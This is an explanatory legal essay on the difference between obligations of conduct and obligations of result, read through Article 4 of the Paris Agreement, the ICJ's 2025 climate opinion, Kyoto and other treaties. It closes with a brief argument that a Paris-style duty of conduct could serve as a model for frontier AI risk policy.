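# Obligations of conduct and obligations of result in the Paris Agreement's pledges, and what a duty of conduct would require of states on frontier AI

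## What the Paris Agreement asks of a state that makes a climate pledge

The Paris Agreement is a climate change treaty that states adopted in December 2015 and that entered into force on 4 November 2016. Each party sets its own climate pledge, or nationally determined contribution (NDC), and communicates a new one every five years. The treaty is binding in international law, but a party can miss its pledge without breaching it. For example, a government that promised to cut its emissions by 40% by 2035, passed and enforced the necessary laws, and still achieved only 33% could well have complied with the treaty.

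Each party to the Paris Agreement must make a pledge and work towards it at home, but none undertook to reach it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, confirmed this reading on 23 July 2025 in an opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The opinion is an authoritative statement of the law, though it does not itself bind any state.

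### The agreement and its five-year cycle

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) laid down general principles and duties in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, which was adopted under the UNFCCC, sets the parties' central aim of holding global warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and trying to keep it to 1.5 °C. The International Court of Justice regards 1.5 °C as the goal that the parties have since come to treat as primary. The parties share this goal, but the treaty does not divide the work among them. Each state decides its own part in its nationally determined contribution (NDC).

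The pledges vary widely. Werksman (2020), a lead negotiator for the European Union, describes the first batch in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*. The EU offered a carbon target for 2021 to 2030, the United States a target for the single year 2025, and China a promise that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Other states submitted mixtures of policies, some conditional on outside support. The UN climate secretariat records every NDC in a public registry. Because the pledges are in the registry and not in the treaty, a party can change its own without amending the Agreement. Werksman takes this as support for the view that the content of a pledge does not bind the state that made it.

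Bodansky's *Paris Agreement* (2021), an introductory note for the UN's library of international law, describes how the cycle works. Every five years the parties communicate their climate pledges (NDCs). Every two years they report on their emissions and their progress towards the pledges, and technical experts and other governments examine the reports. The parties also hold a global stocktake, a joint assessment of their collective progress. Each party uses the outcome to prepare its next NDC, which should go further than the last. At the first stocktake, in 2023, the parties acknowledged that they were "not yet collectively on track".

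The latest round of pledges shows the cycle running, though unevenly. Between January 2024 and 9 November 2025, 113 parties communicated NDCs, which together cover about 69% of the world's 2019 emissions, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). The treaty has roughly 190 parties, so several dozen had not submitted a new NDC by then. Of the 113, 49 were added after the secretariat prepared its main report on the round, according to the UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers* (2025). Those 49 parties account for only 22 new NDCs because states may pledge jointly, as the EU and its members do.

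### Result, conduct, diligence and breach

An obligation of result is a duty that a state breaches if the required outcome does not come about. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by Friday has this kind of obligation. If the parcel has not arrived by then, the courier has breached it, even after setting off early and taking the best road.

An obligation of conduct is a duty to make the required effort towards an outcome. A state breaches it by making too little effort, not merely by failing to achieve the outcome. International lawyers took the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result from French private law. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* (Mayer 2018) introduces it with the classic example of a doctor. A doctor cannot promise a cure, and it would be unreasonable to hold her liable whenever a patient stays ill. She must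 still treat the patient as well as she can, and she may face a lawsuit or lose her licence if she does not. For Mayer, a practical reason to give states the same kind of obligation on climate change is that nobody can predict what a specific emissions target will cost to meet over a decade or more.

Due diligence is the standard for judging a state's effort under an obligation of conduct. It requires the state to use the means at its disposal, as judged in its circumstances. Maljean-Dubois (2021), in *The No-Harm Principle as the Foundation of International Climate Law*, quotes a more forceful formula from 2011, in which an international chamber that handles seabed disputes described the duty as one "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". A doctor in a village clinic without a scanner does not fall below the standard by failing to scan a patient,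 though a hospital specialist with access to one might. States' means also differ, and the Court accepts that diligence requires more of some than of others. It nonetheless sets a high general standard for climate change, which it calls "stringent", because the threat is grave.

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) defines a breach as conduct that does not conform to an international obligation, whatever the obligation's "origin or character". The definition therefore covers both duties of conduct and duties of result. A breach attributable to a state is a wrongful act, and the state is responsible for it under the opening articles of the official text, the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*.

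A breach is much easier to find with the parcel, where a glance at the doorstep is enough, than with the patient, where someone has to go through the notes and ask which tests the doctor ordered, when she ordered them and what else she could have done. Mayer (2026) argues in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* that a duty of conduct binds a state just as firmly as a duty of result, but that it is hard to say whether a state's efforts were adequate, because that depends on its economy, politics, geography and much else.

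People tend to overlook that a state can also meet its target and still breach a duty of conduct. Suppose a second government makes the same 40% pledge, passes no laws, and reaches 40% anyway because a recession shuts its steelworks. It would have met a duty of result but breached a duty of conduct, at least on the Court's wording, under which a state acts wrongfully when it fails to use the means it has. So although a duty of conduct excuses a government that tried and fell short, it is not simply a weaker version of a duty of result.

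### A binding treaty, a binding clause and a duty to achieve

Arguments about whether the Paris Agreement is "binding" often confuse three questions: whether the instrument is a treaty, whether a given clause in it creates a legal duty, and whether that duty is one of conduct or of result. Werksman points out that in November 2015 the *Financial Times* ran a headline saying the Paris deal would not be a legally binding treaty, when the American secretary of state, John Kerry, had only ruled out binding reduction targets like Kyoto's.

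There is little doubt that the Paris Agreement is a legally binding treaty. States join by formally consenting to be bound, may not attach reservations, and remain bound until they withdraw. The United States has now decided to withdraw for a second time. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009, under which many states also made climate pledges, was a political agreement that was not legally binding.

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but many of its clauses create no legal duty. Under Article 4(4), for example, developed countries "should" take the lead with emission targets for their whole economies, while developing countries "are encouraged" to move towards such targets over time. Bodansky classes the first as a recommendation and the second as encouragement. Other clauses record a shared understanding, such as that adapting to climate change is a challenge for everyone. A government that ignored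 these clauses might embarrass itself, but it would not be in breach of them.

Both sentences of Article 4(2) use "shall", and the Court held that both create legal duties for each party individually. In the first sentence, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs "that it intends to achieve". The Court classified this as a duty of result, but the required result is the pledge itself, not a level of emissions. A state that never communicates an NDC is in breach, whatever its emissions. Werksman had described both sentences as obligations of conduct. The Court's classification of the first sentence is stricter, since a government that owes a result cannot excuse a missing pledge by saying it tried to draft one and ran out of time.

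Under the second sentence, each state "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving" what its NDC sets out. These measures are the laws, administrative action and enforcement through which a state pursues its pledge. This is a duty of conduct, though scholars once disagreed about whether it was a duty at all. Mayer records that Bodansky had read the sentence as stating an aim, whereas the legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani saw a binding obligation of conduct in it. By 2021 Bodansky too was listing it among the parties' legal obligations. Some states still told the Court that the provision did not bind them, but the Court rejected that argument in its 2025 climate opinion and added that the measures must be reasonably capable of achieving the pledge.

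Bodansky describes NDCs as "not legally binding", a phrase common in accounts of the treaty. He meant that parties have no obligation to achieve them, and in that sense he is right. But an NDC still has legal consequences. Once a state has communicated its pledge, its domestic measures must aim to achieve it, so a state that pledges more must aim for more.

The arrangement was a compromise between the European Union, which wanted the targets to be as binding as possible, and the Obama administration, which could not commit the United States to a target that might need new legislation from Congress.

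### How Kyoto's fixed targets differed

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised states negotiated their emission limits with one another and wrote them into the treaty. The protocol set targets for 37 states and the European Union, which had to cut their emissions by an average of 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets. Each state with a target owed a result. It had to keep its emissions over the period within its assigned amount, and having a good reason for exceeding that amount did not satisfy the obligation. The Court confirmed in 2025 that a state which missed its Kyoto target may have committed a wrongful act. Some states accepted a second set of targets for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment containing them entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. States have agreed on no further Kyoto targets since.

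| | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Copenhagen Accord (2009) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a treaty? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who sets a state's target? | The parties, by negotiation | The state itself | The state itself |
| Must the state have a target or pledge? | Yes, if it is on the list of industrialised states | No legal duty | Yes (result) |
| Must it work towards it? | It must meet it, by whatever means | No legal duty | Yes (conduct) |
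| Is missing it a breach? | Yes | No | Not in itself |

### Why the Paris form comes up for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A national frontier AI risk policy is a state's own declared aims and measures for preventing serious harm from frontier AI developed or used under its jurisdiction. No treaty yet requires a state to communicate and pursue such a policy as Article 4(2) does for climate pledges, so applying the Paris form to AI is an argument by analogy. Bodansky suggested that Paris could be a model for other environmental problems that touch on sensitive domestic matters, and Werksman asked whether it might be one for multilateral negotiations more generally, but neither was writing about AI.

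A duty of conduct is attractive for frontier AI because an obligation of result, like the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets, would be hard to negotiate. Kyoto's negotiators could count tonnes of greenhouse gas against a 1990 baseline. Negotiators on AI would first have to agree on what to limit, such as the computing power used to train a model or the dangerous things a model can do, and then on a figure. Each government would also have to accept that it would be in breach if a private company on its territory exceeded the limit, however closely the government had supervised it. Many governments would refuse, and the talks could go on for years while the models improved.

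A clause modelled on the Paris Agreement would let states agree to act before they agreed on limits. Each state would declare its own aims to the others and owe them a serious effort to carry those aims out. Climate law began similarly. The 1992 convention required all parties to draw up programmes to limit climate change, and industrialised parties to adopt national policies as well, but binding limits on emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol five years later.

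A weakness of a duty of conduct is that a state could pledge very little and then pursue it faithfully. The Court has partly addressed this for climate pledges. It held that governments do not have unlimited discretion over what goes into an NDC, and that merely communicating one is not enough. It could say so largely because the parties had already agreed on a temperature goal, so a judge can assess whether a pledge contributes adequately to it. If states signed an AI clause with no shared goal, a judge would have far less basis for finding a weak policy inadequate.

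## How to tell whether a treaty clause demands conduct or a result

Treaties rarely state which kind of duty a clause creates. The Paris Agreement contains neither the phrase "obligation of conduct" nor "obligation of result", so the Court had to interpret the two sentences of Article 4(2) to classify them. Before classifying another clause, a reader needs to know that international lawyers have used these terms in two senses, one in which a duty of conduct is the lighter kind of duty and one in which it is the stricter kind.

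### The history of the distinction

French lawyers distinguish duties of conduct from duties of result by who bears the risk of failure. A doctor owes a duty of conduct, so the patient bears the risk that treatment will fail. Someone who owes a result bears that risk themselves, because they have more or less guaranteed the result. A duty of conduct is therefore lighter than a duty of result.

The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, took up the distinction in the 1970s while drafting rules on state responsibility. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who prepared the drafts, kept the French terms but redefined them according to how precisely a treaty specifies what a state must do. Draft article 20 covered duties to adopt "a particular course of conduct", and draft article 21 covered duties to achieve a result by means the state chooses.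 Draft article 23 covered duties to prevent an event. Under this scheme, a duty of conduct was the stricter kind because it left the state no choice of means.

Suppose a state promises to repeal a named law by the end of June. Ago would have called this an obligation of conduct, because the treaty specifies the act itself. In the French sense it is an obligation of result, because a government that has not repealed the law by July is in breach however hard it lobbied its parliament. Bruno Simma, a German member of the International Law Commission, remarked that this reversal had gone unnoticed for years (*Summary record of the 2571st meeting*, 1999). He also doubted that the distinction was a classic of continental European law in general, because German lawyers hardly used it.

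By 1999 James Crawford had taken over the drafts, and he wanted to delete all three articles. His main reason, according to the International Law Commission's report on that year's session, was that nothing else in the draft depended on them, since a breach had the same consequences whichever kind of duty it violated. Crawford also objected to Ago's commentary on article 21, which implied that a state violated a human right only when it failed to offer redress. He replied that a state that promises not to torture people is not promising to compensate them afterwards.

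Another member quoted the French international lawyer Pierre-Marie Dupuy in support. In *Reviewing the difficulties of codification*, Dupuy (1999) had called Ago's classification useless because it was "too rigid and too approximate". He proposed the terms "obligation to endeavour" and "obligation to achieve", which name the French distinction more clearly and would have prevented much of the confusion.

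The Commission left the three articles out of its final text of 2001 because the text's general definition of a breach made them unnecessary. Crawford wanted lawyers to keep using the distinction, but he thought it belonged to the interpretation of the particular rule that binds a state, not to the general law on what happens after a breach. The Court now uses it in that way and in the French sense.

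### Five steps for reading a clause

No court has laid down a fixed test, but the considerations that courts rely on fit into five steps.

1. **Find the verb.** "Shall" normally signals a legal duty and "should" normally does not. The verb that follows "shall" gives the first clue to the kind of duty. "Publish", "communicate" and "reduce" suggest a result, while "endeavour", "promote" and "cooperate" suggest conduct.

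2. **Find what the verb governs.** It may be a document, an act of government, the behaviour of private companies or a state of the world. "Shall achieve a 40% cut" and "shall pursue measures with the aim of achieving a 40% cut" contain the same number. In the longer version, though, the state owes measures, and the number only fixes what they must aim at.

3. **Ask whether the state controls the outcome.** A government can decide whether to publish a report. It has only partial control over what companies do, and less still over whether other governments will sign an agreement. The weaker its control, the less likely it is to have guaranteed the outcome. States can still choose to take that risk, so this is evidence and not proof.

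4. **Ask whether failure alone would be wrongful.** Picture a state that did everything in its power and still failed. If it is in breach, it owed a result. Then picture a state that did nothing and was lucky. If it is in breach, it owed conduct. Crawford gave the example of embassies, which the host state must take all appropriate steps to protect. A host state that takes no such steps may be in breach even if nobody ever attacks the building.

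5. **Check the context and purpose.** Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which governs how to interpret treaties, requires a reader to give words their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning also count, as does practice that shows such an agreement.

The fourth step comes close to restating the definitions, so it cannot settle a difficult case alone and is most useful as a check on the other steps. If they point to an obligation of result, a state that did its utmost and still failed would be a wrongdoer. If that seems absurd for the clause in question, the reader has probably missed something.

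The steps can point to different answers. The Court treats the elements of Article 31 as a single operation, so context can overturn an answer that the verb seemed to give. In its 2025 climate opinion, as circulated by the United Nations, the Court held that Article 4(1) of the 1992 climate convention creates binding duties. It relied on the word "shall" together with the convention's purpose, its procedure for reviewing implementation, and the fact that the parties had been filing the required reports.

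Article 4(1) also contains an easy example of each kind of duty. Each party must publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions. The verb's object is a document, and the government controls whether that document is published. The Court classified this duty as an obligation of result in paragraph 203. Each party must also cooperate in developing and spreading technologies that reduce emissions. No government can cooperate on its own or guarantee that an invention will work, and the Court classified this duty as one of conduct.

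### "Ensure" in the law of the sea

A company that wants to mine the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction needs a state to sponsor it. Article 139 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the sponsoring state a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the convention's rules on mining. In paragraph 110 of *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) read this phrase as a duty of due diligence, even though "ensure" means "guarantee" in everyday English.

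The Chamber's reasons mostly concern control. "Ensure" here governs the behaviour of a private company. Treaties often use the word in this setting, the Chamber observed, because it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation a company commits, but too lenient to apply only the general rule that a company's acts are not the state's own. A duty of diligence lies between these two approaches.

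The wording in other languages supported the same reading. The French text has *veiller à* and the Spanish *velar*, both of which mean something like "to watch over". A guarantee would also be hard to reconcile with the convention's exemption from liability. A sponsoring state is not liable for damage caused by a company's violations if the state has adopted laws and taken administrative measures reasonably appropriate for securing compliance.

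"Ensure" can also impose an obligation of result rather than one of diligence. It did so in the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits, which Mayer gives as his example of an obligation of result. The meaning depends on what the state must ensure. Under Kyoto, that was a national emissions total within a negotiated ceiling. A government did not control every factory and car on its territory, but it had several years to correct its course and could buy allowances from other states to cover an excess. The parties accepted the risk that remained.

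### "Pursue" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) poses the opposite problem, because its wording seems to require only effort. In Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures towards ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The first three steps all suggest a duty of conduct, because the verb is "pursue", its object is "negotiations", and no state can complete a negotiation alone. A duty to negotiate normally requires a state to negotiate meaningfully, but not to reach an agreement.

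In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court went further and found "an obligation to achieve a precise result" (paragraph 99), which was nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, through good-faith negotiations. The judges then declared unanimously that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" such negotiations. Burroughs (2026), in *Remarks of John Burroughs*, offers two explanations. One is the structure of the treaty, which names the elimination of nuclear weapons as a goal and sets out steps towards it, from stopping their spread to ending the arms race and then negotiating their elimination. The other is the judges' awareness of how catastrophic a nuclear war would be.

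The International Court of Justice (1996) found a duty to disarm in one treaty, but it did not read every nuclear treaty so generously. Earlier in the same opinion, it decided that treaties on the possession, deployment and testing of nuclear weapons might foreshadow a general ban on using the weapons but did not amount to one.

Burroughs, an analyst at a group of lawyers who campaign for nuclear disarmament, considers the reading of Article VI reasonable, but it is hard to apply. The treaty sets no date for disarmament, which depends on several governments agreeing. If one of them blocks the talks, the others also miss the result, and it is unclear whether they are all in breach or from what moment. Courts should therefore be slow to extend this reading to other treaties. But a negotiator who wants to promise only effort cannot rely on the word "pursue", particularly in a treaty that names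 a precise goal and deals with a grave danger.

### "Adopt national policies" in the 1992 climate convention

Under Article 4(2)(a) of the 1992 climate convention, each industrialised party "shall adopt national policies and take corresponding measures" to mitigate climate change by limiting its emissions. Adopting a policy is within a government's control, so the first three steps suggest an obligation of result that a state can satisfy easily. It could publish a ten-page strategy, announce a few grants and claim to have complied.

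The Court agreed in 2025 that the duty to adopt policies and measures is an obligation of result, but held that a state does not comply by adopting them "as a mere formality". Under paragraph 208, they must be "able to achieve the required goal", so they need a real capacity to limit emissions, but the state does not guarantee that emissions will fall as planned.

This is hard to reconcile with the Court's 2010 judgment in Pulp Mills, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a shared river. There the Court described a duty to adopt and enforce regulatory or administrative measures as an obligation of conduct, in a passage that ITLOS quoted a year later. The two clauses look alike but have opposite labels. One possible explanation is that the 2010 description included enforcement. A state can finish adopting a policy, whereas enforcement goes on indefinitely and depends on how other people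 behave. But the 1992 clause also includes "corresponding measures", so this explanation is incomplete.

In most disputes, whether this is called a duty of conduct or of result would matter less than it seems, because either way a judge would have to examine the state's policies and ask whether they could work. The distinction matters when a government tries to adopt a policy and ends up with none. Suppose a minister drafts a serious climate law, campaigns for it and loses the vote in parliament, and the state has no other policy. The state would be in breach of a duty of result, but under a duty of conduct it could at least argue that it had complied. It would have to show that it had no other means available, such as regulations that needed no vote.

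### Two misreadings of the labels

Obligations of conduct are binding, though some governments think they are not really so. When the Commission debated the subject in 1999, a member named Economides complained that many states wrongly believed such obligations never entailed responsibility, and he wanted the final articles to warn them. The misconception came up again in the climate proceedings. The Court answered in paragraphs 207 and 208 that the duties it had identified in the 1992 convention bind whether they concern conduct or result, and that a state can incur responsibility for breaching either kind.

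A duty of conduct need not be light, either. French lawyers treat it as the lighter kind and Ago treated it as the heavier, but in paragraph 175 the Court declined to rank the two. Examples show why its caution makes sense. The duty to publish an inventory is one of result, but a modest statistics office can fulfil it. A state with a duty of conduct to use all the means at its disposal to restrain emissions across its economy may have to rewrite its energy, transport and farming laws.

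Procedural duties, such as reporting, can be obligations of result even though they consist of doing something. The Court classified the 1992 convention's duties to publish inventories and to communicate information to the other parties as obligations of result, while acknowledging that they also prescribe particular actions. Ago used the terms differently, and in his sense a duty to file a specified report would be one of conduct. This difference probably explains some of the confusion about procedural duties, and it may explain why Werksman described the duty to communicate a climate pledge as one of conduct.

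### Is the distinction too unstable to use?

These cases could be used to argue that the distinction between conduct and result is unreliable. "Ensure" created a duty of diligence in the law of the sea but a fixed obligation under Kyoto, "pursue" was read as requiring a result in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Court classified duties to adopt measures differently in 2010 and 2025. In 1999, some members of the International Law Commission had argued more generally that the two kinds of duty form a continuum, and that lawyers classify a duty according to a subjective sense of how likely success is. Other members pointed out that international courts had rarely used the distinction. Al-Khasawneh, also a member, conceded at the Commission's *2574th meeting* (1999) that it had always known the distinction might be difficult to apply.

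The Court accepts part of this. It wrote in paragraph 175 that the distinction between conduct and result is "not necessarily an impermeable one", that some duties have features of both, and that not every provision readily fits either category. In paragraph 204 it recalled a 1997 judgment that listed "obligations of performance" as a third category. It therefore wants each provision examined on its own terms.

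The complaint about rare use has since lost its force, as the Court could cite its own judgments of 2007, 2010 and 2022 when it called the distinction useful. The charge of subjectivity is more serious, but it applies mainly to an approach that classifies a clause first and deduces its meaning from the label. Simma avoided this problem when he defended the distinction in 1999. He thought its value was "cognitive rather than normative", meaning that it helps a lawyer understand a rule but does not determine what the rule requires. On that view, a lawyer applies the label last, to summarise what the text, context and purpose have already shown. Most of the apparent inconsistency then disappears, because "ensure" produced different duties in clauses that governed different things. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, remains a case that few readers could have predicted from its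 words.

The classification also matters in a dispute, as several members of the Commission argued, because it helps establish whether and when a breach occurred. Suppose a treaty requires a state to halve its emissions by 2035, and the state has done nothing in the five years to 2030. A complaint in 2030 will usually be premature if the state owes only the result, but the inaction may already be a breach if the state owes conduct.

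## Article 4 read clause by clause

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement contains both duties of conduct and duties of result, and Article 4(2) has one of each in consecutive sentences. Most of the duties of result concern paperwork. A state must have a climate pledge (NDC), submit it on time, explain it and account for it. The main duty of conduct concerns the state's domestic climate measures.

The table applies the five steps to the clauses on pledges. "Court" marks a classification the International Court of Justice made in its 2025 climate opinion. "Steps" marks one the Court did not make but which the wording and context support.

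| Clause | Operative words | Type of duty | What counts as breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(2), first sentence | "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs "that it intends to achieve" | Result, procedural (Court) | Having no current NDC, or (steps) filing one in bad faith |
| 4(2), second sentence | "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of the NDC | Conduct, substantive (Court) | Making too little effort, whether or not the state meets its NDC |
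| 4(3) | Each new NDC "will represent a progression" and reflect the "highest possible ambition" | Mainly conduct, on the Court's reasoning, though some scholars doubt that it is a duty | Pledging less than last time, or less than the state could with its utmost effort |
| 4(8) | "shall provide the information necessary for clarity, transparency and understanding" | Result (steps) | Leaving out required information |
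| 4(9) | "shall communicate" an NDC "every five years", informed by the global stocktake | Result (Court, for the communication) | Missing the deadline, or (steps) ignoring the stocktake |
| 4(12) | NDCs "shall be recorded in a public registry" | Result (Court), though the secretariat does the recording | Hard to breach separately from the duty to communicate |
| 4(13) | "shall account for" their NDCs | Result (Court) | Failing to account for the NDC |

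### The paperwork

The Court calls the duty in the first sentence of Article 4(2) procedural, meaning that it concerns documents and steps in a process (paragraphs 234 to 236 of the opinion, as circulated by the United Nations). The duty in the second sentence is substantive because it concerns action on emissions.

All three verbs in the first sentence have the pledge as their object. A government that promises a 40% cut by 2035 fulfills its duties to "prepare" and "communicate" on the day it submits the document, years before anyone can know whether the cut will happen. The duty to "maintain" lasts longer and, at the least, prohibits a state from withdrawing its pledge without replacing it.

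The duty to communicate an NDC applies even to a state with almost no emissions. In 2023 the Agreement's compliance committee found that the Holy See had not communicated one, and the Holy See submitted an NDC within the time the committee allowed (Shmakova 2026, *States' Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement*).

Article 4(9) sets the five-year timetable for pledges, and the latest round was due in February 2025. According to Shmakova, 163 countries had still not prepared their pledges in August, and 122 of the 195 parties had submitted theirs by the end of the annual climate conference in November. The February date comes from a decision of the parties and not from the treaty, but a late state could not easily rely on that distinction, because Article 4(9) requires states to communicate their pledges in accordance with such decisions.

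Under the same paragraph, the outcomes of the global stocktake must inform each pledge. A government controls whether it considers a report, so the steps point to a duty of result here too, but a modest one, which is to take the stocktake into account. Shmakova reads the clause as also requiring a state to compare its own efforts with the collective shortfall and adjust its targets to help close the gap. That reading is harder to accept because Article 14(3) lets parties respond to the stocktake "in a nationally determined manner".

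Article 4(8) requires each party to explain its pledge, following rules that the parties adopt together. Some of the required information is easy to check, such as the year against which a party measures its cuts. The rules also require each party to explain how it considers its pledge fair and ambitious. A party that leaves out this explanation has not provided the required information, but it probably has if it gives one, even if it only praises its own pledge.

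Article 4(13) requires parties to account for their pledges. They must also "promote" accuracy and consistency, which suggests an obligation of conduct, and ensure "the avoidance of double counting". Double counting happens when two states claim the same cut, for example after one has paid for a solar farm in the other. Because "ensure" applies here to a state's own bookkeeping, it is better read as imposing an obligation of result. A state can miss its target, even by a wide margin, and still comply with Article 4(13) if it reports the miss accurately and on time.

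The Court's treatment of Article 4(12) is harder to follow. The Court says in paragraph 235 that under this clause parties "shall" register their pledges, and in paragraph 236 it lists failure to register them as a breach. But the clause, which Werksman quotes, provides that pledges "shall be recorded in a public registry maintained by the secretariat". Because the secretariat does the recording, a state has little left to do once it has sent in its pledge, and it is hard to see how the state could breach Article 4(12) without also breaching its duty to communicate.

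### What "intends" excludes

In the first sentence of Article 4(2), the words "that it intends to achieve" come closest to addressing the outcome, but they describe the pledge and do not add another act for the state to perform. Each state owes the others a pledge that it means to carry out. If the negotiators had written "that it shall achieve", they would have created a duty of result for emissions.

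The Court quoted the phrase but did not explain what it adds. In *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake*, Minnerop (2025) reports that one school of thought sees it as an expectation of good faith, and suggests that it could instead confirm that the state intends the pledge to bind it. The good-faith reading fits the words better. Someone who tells her friends that she intends to run a marathon has misled them if she has no such plans, but she has not guaranteed that she will finish.

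On this reading, the phrase excludes a pledge made in bad faith. Suppose a cabinet approves a 40% cut, but its minutes record that the figure is for the conference only and that no ministry is to act on it. The state does not intend to achieve the pledge it has communicated, so it would be in breach of the first sentence before anyone could assess its domestic measures.

Few governments would put their bad faith in writing, so a judge would normally have to infer it from what the state did. An energy plan that made the target impossible, adopted in the same month as the pledge, would be good evidence. Optimism, poor planning or later failure to meet the target would not be enough.

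A change of government is a more common problem. Suppose a new administration leaves its predecessor's pledge in the registry but announces that it has abandoned the target. The duty to "maintain" a pledge continues over time, and the pledge must be one that the state "intends to achieve", so the administration arguably must either pursue the old pledge or replace it. The Court did not address this situation. The administration would in any case have difficulty complying with the second sentence, which requires it to keep pursuing measures.

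### The duty to pursue measures

The second sentence of Article 4(2) requires states to "pursue" measures aimed at achieving their pledges, but not to achieve them. The word "domestic" also suggests that a state could not comply by doing nothing at home and buying all its emissions cuts from abroad.

The sentence begins with "Parties", whereas the first begins with "Each Party". Some scholars had argued from the plural that the clause addressed the parties as a group and placed no duty on any one of them. The Court rejected that argument in paragraph 251, reading "Parties" as "all parties", each with its own obligation. It also held that the obligation is one of conduct, as most of the states in the proceedings had said.

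According to paragraph 252, a state must therefore act with due diligence, including over what private companies do. Under paragraph 253, the state owes its best efforts, not a guarantee, and must be "proactive", which may include being vigilant enough to make its laws and enforcement work. The standard is stringent because of the law of due diligence, not the wording of this clause.

The Court requires measures to be "reasonably capable" of achieving the pledge, so a sincere aim is not enough. A government might sincerely aim to cut emissions by 40% through an advertising campaign about switching off lights, but it would not comply, because the campaign could not achieve that cut. The French text supports this reading. It has no comma before the equivalent of "with the aim of", which ties the aim more closely to the measures, though the Court did not discuss this. A state must therefore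 honestly intend to achieve its pledge under the first sentence and take adequate measures under the second.

Werksman, who negotiated for the European Union, thinks Article 4(2) should be read exactly as written. The EU had wanted binding targets, but it came to accept a duty of conduct because the text tied that duty to the objectives of each pledge, which made the duty possible to verify. It also helped that the Obama administration was already working hard to meet an earlier, non-binding pledge, and the new clause would oblige a later American government to make the same kind of effort.

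### Whether "will" creates a duty

Article 4(3) provides that each party's next NDC "will represent a progression" beyond its current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". Because "will" is neither "shall" nor "should", the verb alone does not settle whether this is a legal duty. In paragraph 240, the Court acknowledged that the parties had not used "shall" but held that "will" is prescriptive here and not merely an encouragement.

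Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, finds the Court's aim appealing but its logic weak. Eleven of the nineteen paragraphs in Article 4 use "shall", so the negotiators knew how to create a duty when they wanted one. Article 4(3) uses "will" instead. That word appears in two other places in Article 4, both times only as a prediction, such as that emissions "will" take longer to peak in developing countries. Rajamani concludes that Article 4(3) is a prediction with a strong expectation attached, but not an obligation.

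The drafting history supports her. Shmakova points out that negotiators changed "shall" to "will" in the later drafts. The French and Russian texts use the future tense here but the present tense in the binding clauses.

The negotiators also paid close attention to such words. Werksman recalls that in the final session the French presidency presented a text in which "shall" had replaced "should" in the clause on developed countries' emission targets. The United States objected, the presidency called the change a clerical error, and the secretariat restored "should". The same people are unlikely to have chosen "will" as a synonym for "shall".

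Even so, a government would take a risk by treating Article 4(3) as a mere forecast, because a judge would probably start from the Court's reading. Shmakova offers a compromise in which Article 4(3) creates no separate obligation but shapes what a state must put into the pledge it owes under Article 4(2).

The Court used Article 4(3) to limit what states may pledge. Pledges must become more demanding over time, and each must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the 1.5 °C goal. A state must do its utmost to make its pledge reflect its highest possible ambition. What this requires depends on the state's past emissions, level of development and national circumstances, and the Court gave no figure for any state. These limits apply to the content of a pledge and do not cover whether the state later meets it.

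### Whether a weak pledge breaches Article 4(2)

Before it turned to Article 4(3), the Court had suggested that a pledge's content matters. It said in paragraph 236 that preparing, communicating and maintaining a pledge as a formality is not enough, and that the pledge's content is "equally relevant to determine compliance". It supported this by referring to its earlier reading of the 1992 climate convention, under which industrialised states must adopt policies that are able to limit emissions.

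Rajamani objects that the two duties differ in kind. The duty in the 1992 convention is substantive, so it makes sense to ask whether a state's policies could work. The duty in the first sentence of Article 4(2) is procedural, like a law that requires builders to submit plans before starting work but does not require the buildings to be well designed, and it is "a bit more of a stretch" to read requirements about content into it.

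The Agreement's compliance procedure is consistent with this objection, since the compliance committee has taken up the cases of 171 parties over missing pledges but may not examine what a pledge contains. The criticism does not come from an opponent of strong obligations, since Rajamani was counsel in the proceedings for Vanuatu, which wanted them.

In the Court's defence, its sentence refers to "the obligations under Article 4", in the plural, whereas Rajamani quotes it in the singular. If the Court meant Article 4 as a whole, paragraph 236 may only introduce the limits the Court later derives from Article 4(3) and other clauses, and need not depend on the comparison with the 1992 convention.

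A procedural duty is also a duty to produce something in particular. A blank sheet headed "nationally determined contribution" would not satisfy the first sentence on any reading, and the words "that it intends to achieve" impose a condition on what a state submits. The disagreement is therefore about how much content the first sentence requires a contribution to have.

In paragraph 244, the Court also argued, less convincingly, that the rules on transparency and accounting would be meaningless if states could pledge whatever they liked. But publicity can embarrass a government that has pledged very little, even if it was legally free to do so.

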